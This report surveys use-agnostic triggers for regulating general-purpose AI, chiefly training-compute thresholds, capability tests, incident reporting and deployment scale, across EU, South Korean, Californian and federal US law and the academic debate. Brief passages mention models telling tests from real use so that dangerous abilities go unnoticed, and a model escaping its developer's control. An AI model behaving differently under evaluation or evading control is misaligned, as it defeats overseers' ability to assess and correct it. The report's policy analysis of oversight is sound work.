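# Triggers for AI oversight that do not depend on knowing how a model will be used

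## Why regulators look for triggers other than use

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) cannot examine every system, so they need a rule for deciding which ones deserve attention. The usual rule is based on how a system is used. Lawmakers set different duties for medical devices, lending and hiring, and a company can tell from what it sells which duties apply. This approach, called use-based regulation, is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into many different products. A developer finishes such a model before anyone knows everything people will do with it.

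Regulators have therefore looked for other facts to act on. In this report, a trigger is a fact about a model, a developer or an event that, once established, creates a duty of oversight, whether a law imposes the duty or a company adopts it voluntarily. A threshold is the number or description that determines when the trigger takes effect. For example, the computing power used to train a model is a trigger, and the European Union's figure of 10^25 operations is a threshold. A use-agnostic trigger is one that a regulator can apply without knowing what the model is for. Four are in use or under discussion: training compute, capability test results, incidents and the scale of deployment.

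### Rules that follow the use

The EU's AI Act shows the difficulty, because the EU first based it on use and then had to add something else. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of the Act, sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", as European product safety law already did. A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component in a product that already needed independent checks, such as a machine, a toy or a medical device, or if its purpose appeared on a list in an annex. The listed purposes included marking exam papers and assessing credit risk (Notaries of Europe, *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Providers of high-risk systems had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness before they could sell them.

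A rule based on purpose can place the burden on uses where the stakes are high. Software that scores written answers, for example, may help a pupil practise at home, or it may decide who gets into a university. Its function is the same in both cases, but the stakes are very different.

But somebody has to declare a purpose, and under the draft this was whatever the provider specified in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The provider of a model that translates, answers questions and generates images on request has no definite purpose to specify. In November 2021, the Council of the EU (2021), where the governments of the member states negotiate, concluded that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, so putting one on the market should not in itself trigger any of the law's requirements. Whoever gave the system a purpose, by selling it under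 their own name for a listed use or by building it into a regulated product, would become the provider and take on the duties.

This was consistent, but it allocated the burden oddly. A small firm that turned a large developer's model into an exam-marking product would have had to answer for data quality and robustness, while the developer, which knew far more about how the model came to behave as it did, would only have had to cooperate "as appropriate". The list of purposes was also limited. The European Commission said it covered systems whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so soon, and the Commission could add new uses only within areas the law had already fixed.

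Legislators then added separate rules for general-purpose models, and the EU adopted the Act in that form in June 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of official answers from 2025, the rules for AI systems still depend on the context of use, while the rules for a model apply "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use". A company that builds a product on its own model may fall under both. People still disagree about whether lawmakers should have kept to rules based on use alone.

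Regulators can learn roughly what a general-purpose model is used for, but only after its release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that California's governor requested, points out that such a model could in theory serve almost any field but in practice has a narrower pattern of use. Anthropic's data, for example, showed people using its model Claude mostly for software development and technical writing. But regulators can learn little from typical use about the rare uses that cause harm.

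### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of timing is older than AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that early on, when people could still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

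The early half of the dilemma arises because regulators know too little about a new technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the late half to social causes. People and institutions arrange their behaviour around the technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it and resist control.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. His best-known remedy was corrigibility, which means preferring decisions that can later be corrected at reasonable cost. Genus and Stirling argue that later writers have taken up this part of his work and neglected the rest, including his advice to keep several technical options open and to manage how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. If nobody can know the right threshold for a trigger at the start, it matters a good deal how easily the threshold can be changed later.

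The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed, while acting too early may entrench measures that do not work. This adds to the passage from Collingridge the point that regulation itself can become hard to undo.

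Use-agnostic triggers do not resolve the dilemma, but they give a regulator information at very different points along it. A developer can know its training compute before the model exists, but the figure is little help in predicting consequences. An incident report provides much more information about consequences, but only after they have begun.

### The four triggers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they can estimate the figure before training starts, earlier than any of the other three facts. They also hold the records, although the companies that run the data centres may be able to check them. There is no agreed standard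 for measuring compute, and most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The EU also counts later work such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Compute is also only a proxy for what regulators care about. More of it lowers a model's prediction error quite smoothly, but practical abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored.

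A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, especially in dangerous domains, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The threshold is a described level of ability or a test score. This trigger relates much more directly to misuse than compute does, and the EU AI Act reflects that. Under *Article 51*, high-impact capabilities place a model in the stricter class, and crossing the compute line only creates a presumption that the model has them. However, capability results come later than compute figures, because testing requires a model, and the developer normally sees them first. Outsiders can repeat a test if they have access and permission, but Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use,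 so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

An incident trigger imposes a duty after a harm, a near miss or a loss of control. Most such events happen after release, though a model can also misbehave inside the company that built it. A regulator need not list the possible harms in advance. It can ask for reports of any event that causes material harm to life, property or financial interests, and so learn of dangers nobody foresaw. The information is scattered among developers, business customers, individual users and, sometimes, journalists. Whoever designs a reporting system must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file it and who can read it. Those who hold the information may also not want to share it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting in other fields, including reporting of adverse reactions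 to vaccines.

Deployment scale measures how widely a model is used, counted in users, business customers, queries or downloads. Nobody can know it before release, though the developer may have forecasts. A company that runs its model on its own servers can count the traffic. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, may have little idea how widely it is used, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking the platforms that host such models for periodic reports. Little of this information is currently public. In a 2024 index of developers' transparency, the average score on downstream impact was 15 percent, the lowest of any area. Counting users also treats someone who drafts emails with a model the same as someone who decides benefit claims with it. Bommasani and colleagues sensibly want the type of use to count as well as the amount, but that partly returns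 to use-based regulation.

### What a trigger sets off

How accurate a trigger must be depends on its consequences. The mildest is notification, in which the developer tells an authority that the model exists. The next is closer examination, in which officials request documents or test the model. A trigger may also bring mandatory safeguards, such as risk assessment or stronger security. The most severe consequence may be a halt, in which the developer must withhold or withdraw the model.

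European law contains all of these. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models, can then demand information and evaluate the model. Providers of models in the stricter class must assess and reduce risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or intrusion. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can request further mitigation if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the most extreme case. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office has said it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may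 use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns.

If a trigger wrongly catches a harmless model and the only consequence is notification, the developer loses some staff time. If the consequence is a halt, the developer loses a product, and so does everyone who has built on it. This is why two works give compute much the same role. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which is broadly in favour of thresholds, describes them as a filter that should lead to further scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues, who are less enthusiastic, advise against relying on compute alone and think it may work best as a cheap first screen. But a model that passes the first screen unnoticed may never reach the examination that would have exposed it, so missing a model can do a lot of harm even where a false alarm does little. That is a reason to set the threshold low and to have a second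 way of selecting models for examination.

Timing also limits the choice of trigger, because a duty can apply only after its trigger occurs. Bommasani and colleagues observe that it is hard to require a developer to handle training data well if the developer learns only after deployment that the rule applies. Incidents and user numbers can justify a recall or a new evaluation, but they come too late to affect how the developer trained the model.

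### Three tests for a trigger

A trigger can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a model or developer that comes under oversight without posing the risk in question, and a false negative is one that poses the risk but escapes oversight. A single badly chosen threshold can produce both. For example, a law might apply only to companies above a certain number of employees, which would be an entity-based trigger, one based on the developer instead of the model. Bommasani and colleagues warn that such a law could miss DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly influential models with a small organisation, and also cover a huge firm from another industry that was only trying AI out.

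Gaming means changing what is measured, or how it is reported, to stay on the favourable side of a threshold without reducing the risk. It need not involve false figures. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and warn that such rules can fail because so few companies act on them. Outsiders then have trouble telling whether a company is exempt or has interpreted the definition to suit itself. It therefore matters, for each trigger, whether anyone besides the developer can check the fact it depends on.

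A trigger's adaptability depends on whether it responds to changes in the technology or its uses without being updated and, if not, on who can update it and how quickly. Developers have lately improved their models by letting them compute for longer while working out an answer, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. Training compute does not include that computation. Lowering a training-compute threshold would cover more models but still leave it out, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value. In the EU, the Commission can amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks through delegated acts, which change details without reopening the whole law.

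An incident trigger adapts more easily because its definition of harm may already cover new kinds of harm. But reporting systems in other fields have sometimes covered so much that important reports were lost among the rest. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it as reports come in. A regulator who follows that advice will have fewer false alarms at first, but will be slower to hear about unexpected uses.

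## What the laws in force and proposed use as triggers

Most legislatures that have tried to regulate general-purpose models by something other than their use have started with training compute. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and South Korea use 10^26. American laws usually add a second threshold based on the developer's revenue or spending, so that the heaviest duties fall only on large companies. The texts differ in these numbers, which political debate tends to focus on, and at least as much in whether a developer can contest its model's classification, whether an official can apply the rules to a model below the threshold, and who can change the threshold once it is out of date.

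### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The AI Act's stricter class consists of models with "systemic risk". To fall into this class under Article 51, a model must have high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which only creates a presumption that a model meets the standard, stays fixed. A model that just crosses the threshold today may be far less capable than the most advanced models.

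Under Article 52, the provider of such a model can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to substantiate this, and if the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the stricter class. Putting the burden on the provider makes sense because the provider has the test results. But even a successful rebuttal requires time and legal advice from a small company.

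To catch false negatives, the Act also lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the size of the model and its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results and how many people use it. The provider must wait at least six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reassess it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts this power to designate smaller models among the main differences between the EU's rules and American bills. The weakness of this power is that a developer below the line has nothing to notify, so the Commission must learn about the model in some other way.

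In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission set a lower threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. The indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission called the criterion indicative because compute is a poor measure of generality. It gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that does not qualify because it can only transcribe speech.

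Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of additional training. If the company cannot find out the original figure, a third of the relevant threshold applies instead. This rule spares the many firms that fine-tune models with little compute, but it also leaves a gap, since removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute than the rule's cutoff.

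The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council can veto the change within three months, or six if either extends the period. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, would not change the figure. The Commission can revise the guidelines without a delegated act, but they do not bind the courts.

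### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose AI systems exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without going back to the National Assembly.

South Korea's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP but also requires a system to meet conditions about how advanced its technology is and how widely and seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. A harmless system is therefore not covered just because it used a lot of compute, but a developer can't tell from its compute records alone whether the duties apply. In the EU, the duty applies once a system crosses the threshold, and any argument about risk comes later. The South Korean decree makes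 risk part of deciding whether the duties apply at all, which gives developers more room to decide that they are exempt.

### How 10^26 became the American figure

The American figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, which made the figures easy to revise. But these requirements rested on a presidential order, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills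 to the order.

In September 2025, California became the first state to put the figure into a law on frontier models, SB 53. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model.

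Under SB 53, all frontier developers must report serious safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. The report includes the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, even though the law avoids regulating by use. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, explain there how it tests for dangerous capabilities, and summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Compute and revenue therefore determine who must have a framework, and the developer's own capability thresholds then determine when further safeguards apply.

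SB 53 targets single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The legislature recognised that the law's thresholds could miss some of these risks. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary.

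New York and Illinois followed California. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, measured cost instead of revenue. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models that a developer had distilled from them (trained on their outputs) for more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. By June 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treated the main definitions in all three states as a common framework. Illinois' SB 315 adds one significant duty. It requires third-party audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies, and it covers only the very largest developers, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The bill was still awaiting the governor's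 signature then, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, lists all three laws as enacted.

### How California weakened its revision clause

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, writing that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". An early version of SB 53 had a mechanism for this, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing. Until January 1, 2027, the bill would have defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. After that, the state's Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation and reviewed the definition every year. The original threshold would have stayed only if the Attorney General adopted no regulation.

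The bill already barred the Attorney General from using this power to extend the definition to developers with fewer resources or to those significantly behind the frontier. If such developers seemed likely to create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to take a proposal to the legislature. But the Attorney General could still have replaced the metric as well as the value, the kind of flexibility Bommasani and colleagues recommended in the report the bill was meant to implement.

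Legislators removed the power before the final vote. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on September 11, lists the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had added that threshold in July to protect smaller startups. Two business groups opposed the bill outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended.

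Only an annual report remains. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also follow any federal definition as far as that fits the law's purposes. These are sensible criteria, and the one on verification directly addresses gaming. But the Department cannot change the definitions itself. If it finds that 10^26 has become the wrong number, lawmakers have to pass a new bill, which the groups that opposed the Attorney General's power can also oppose.

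### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft largely followed the states' definitions. Roll Call reported that its heavier duties would apply to companies with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California uses the same figure.

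On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which grew out of this draft. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but changes the financial test. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Revenue of $50 million over three years is little for a company that can spend $1 billion, so the spending threshold almost alone determines who meets the lower tier's financial test. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. For very large developers, an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department also assesses whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

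Obernolte said in a statement that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). He wants regulation to keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation.

The bill lets an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years to determine "whether an increase is warranted". Yet the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances let a developer reach the same abilities with less compute, which would normally be a reason to lower the compute threshold. The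 Under Secretary could raise the thresholds to exempt models that don't present catastrophic risk, but would need Congress to act to cover dangerous models that fall below 10^26.

Anthropic (2026) proposes a different scope in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The framework would cover developers that both train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

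| Instrument | Line | What crossing it sets off | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Indicatively 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | Notification, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, security | The Commission, by delegated act, unless Parliament or Council objects |
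| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on technology and impact | Risk management, incident monitoring | The government, by decree |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports on training, security and safety tests | The Secretary of Commerce |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; second tier above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency and incident reports; in the second tier also a safety framework and risk assessments | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
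| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California; Illinois adds third-party audits | The state legislatures |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | More than 10^26 operations; tiers at $50 million revenue with $1 billion spending, and at $5 billion with $10 billion, over 36 months | Safety framework and yearly audit; in the top tier also assessment by a licensed body | An Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only; otherwise Congress |
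| Anthropic's framework (proposed) | More than 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Testing, safety framework, risk reports, independent evaluation | Yearly review of the criteria by a government agency |

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. Its 2026 proposal lowers the threshold to 10^25. The company says it wants to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and that it based the figures on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It adds that the compute needed may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. The financial test is meant to identify very large developers.

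The 10^25 FLOP threshold became controversial in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser, responded on social media that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Rules meant for those models would therefore reach developers of much less capable systems, he said, and small firms would find the cost harder to bear than the large laboratories they compete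 with.

Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier, but a model trained with that much compute may still be dangerous, and Anthropic's threshold is meant to track danger. Both sides use the word "frontier", and much of their disagreement is about whether a threshold should track the leading companies or danger. If it tracks the leading companies, it has to rise as they spend more. If it tracks danger, it may have to fall, because better methods produce the same abilities with less compute.

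Sacks's objection about startups would be much stronger if the draft bill dropped the June framework's financial test. Under that test, a company that earned $50 million a year and spent $200 million on research would stay outside the rules however much compute it used. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft bill translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps the test, most startups would be exempt for as long as they stayed small. Sacks would still be partly right to say "eventually", since a well-funded startup can spend $1 billion a year before it earns much. Many of the firms he has in mind may face a 10^25 threshold anyway, because the EU's applies to any developer that offers its model there and exempts nobody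 for low revenue.

Sacks also objects to the oversight a trigger might lead to. In August he argued that an approval regime would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing" and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes Sacks's alternative, which is to rely on product liability to discipline AI companies. Liability needs no compute threshold because a claim starts from harm that has already happened, but for the same reason it does little to identify a dangerous model before it hurts someone.

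Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the draft as too weak. Anthropic's draft has the lower threshold, yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which suggests that the threshold alone is a poor measure of how strict a law is. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet California's figures of 50 people or $1 billion. Anthropic has since called the part of the draft that overrides state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

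According to Hashim, both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's Department of Technology could then recommend a lower threshold every year, but its recommendations would have no effect on developers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, just one official could change the threshold by regulation, and that official could only raise it.

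## The theoretical arguments and the expert survey

Most of the laws and bills above start from training compute. The argument for this is that regulators need an easy way to choose which models to examine, and compute may be the best one they have, though hardly anyone thinks that using a lot of it is dangerous in itself. Some critics reply that compute is too weakly related to risk even for choosing which models to examine. Others say that no fact about a model can show whether it is safe, because safety depends on what people do with it.

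### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using compute as a trigger. It begins with scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. Lower error tends to go with greater ability. A more able model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and people rely on it more, so its failures matter more. None of these links is tight, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". The looseness also compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links (compute to error, error to ability, ability to risk) had a correlation of 0.8, and that nothing else connected compute with risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be only about 0.5.

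In their view, the practical advantages make up for this. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so a duty to protect the model against theft can apply from the first day. Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, whereas a developer might lower a benchmark score and keep the ability it measures. Compute also rises with cost. They estimated that the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, at 2024 prices, so a high threshold does not apply to most small firms and universities.

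Outsiders can also check how much computation a training run uses. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed, so a run of 10^25 operations would need more than 5,000 of them running for ten weeks. A company that rents out that many chips knows it has done so, even if it never sees the model's design or training data.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should select models for scrutiny but should not generally determine which safeguards they need. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine the safeguards. A few precautions, such as security against theft, can be required on the basis of compute alone, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's rebuttable presumption fits this scheme. Heim and Koessler also want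 cruder measures to trigger lighter duties that are easier to reverse, and stricter duties to apply only above higher thresholds. They think most requirements in AI law should not depend on compute at all. For example, rules against discrimination in hiring should apply to the hiring software, and rules on copyright and privacy should cover general-purpose models of every size.

### Adding capability and risk thresholds

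*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) fits this filter into a larger scheme that adds risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might prohibit a system from raising, by more than a given number of percentage points, the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

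Risk thresholds are ideal in theory because they concern harm directly, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for decisions. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute to select which models to examine, capability thresholds to determine when a developer must add safeguards, and risk thresholds mainly to help set the capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how an ability could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers that reach it must add the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

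They see discipline as the main benefit, because a company that has set its limit in advance has less room to persuade itself that a release is acceptable. But the company also has a reason to produce low risk estimates, and somebody must still decide how to weigh harms against benefits. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not to strictly bar the release of any system that exceeds them.

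The better measures in this scheme also require more foresight. To design a capability test, a regulator must guess which abilities matter, whereas setting a compute threshold requires no such guess. To estimate risk, a regulator must consider whole scenarios, including who would use the model, for what purpose and against which defences. Risk thresholds therefore bring back much of the uncertainty about uses that led regulators to look for other triggers.

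### Does compute track risk closely enough?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor measure even for a first selection. She describes the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Cleaner training data, training on the outputs of a larger model, and letting a model look things up can all make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. A new architecture could change the relationship altogether. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can say why a threshold should be 10^25 rather than some other number. She found no justification for the chosen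 number in any of the policies.

Heim and Koessler concede that the proxy is crude but reply that Hooker neglects the threshold's purpose. It is meant as a filter to separate the few models worth examining from the many that are not, which is much easier than measuring risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. Hooker's examples do not really contradict this, because the small models in them are mostly newer than the large ones they beat. The examples show that old models get overtaken, but not that a developer can lead the field at any given time with little compute.

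This reply works for the first model with a dangerous ability, but much less well for later models, which can be cheaper to train and fall below the threshold unless someone lowers it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists training on a larger model's outputs as one way to get comparable abilities while staying under a threshold.

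Computation after training causes a different problem. Heim and Koessler accept that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the original compute would. They suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten, so a regulator worried about abilities at 10^26 would set the threshold at 10^25. They did not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) casts doubt on this, arguing that a user with enough chips might raise a model from below the threshold to the level of models above it by letting it compute for longer on each question. Adding this computation to the count would not solve the problem, because the total would then depend on how somebody uses the model.

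This objection weakens the case for compute as a use-agnostic trigger more than any other. But the gains can level off, and the same paper expresses doubt that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* concludes that compute is an increasingly unreliable proxy, but that policies using it keep advantages that many alternatives lack.

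Hooker also sees loopholes in the counting. Some models use only part of their network for each question, and some products pass a question through several models in turn. When she wrote, no policy specified which parts count. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 by keeping biological data just under half of the total. That developer would not have cut any compute, so Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer can't cut compute without losing ability does not apply. They also say that the exact counting method matters little while the compute of leading models grows about fourfold every year. That is true for a developer quickly passing the threshold, but less so for one that intends to stay just below it.

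Both sides agree that a fixed threshold will go out of date. Hooker would replace it with one that moves automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, and would combine several measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler also discuss automatic thresholds, such as one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model. Both versions depend on how models compare with each other rather than on how dangerous they are. A percentile selects the same share of models whether all or none of them are dangerous. It would also leave developers unsure, before they start training, whether the rules will apply to them, and knowing this early is one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

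Heim and Koessler prefer to leave room for judgment, because they see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include better knowledge that the models above it are harmless and growth in the number of small developers who can afford to cross it. They are puzzled, with some justification, by the Commission's mandate to take account of "increased hardware efficiency". Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25, but they do not make a model trained with that much compute any more dangerous.

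### The case for judging uses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind both compute and capability thresholds, which is that safety is a property of the model. In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails.

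Disinformation is similar, since a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links, where the attacks arrive. They think policymakers chose 10^26 "rather arbitrarily".

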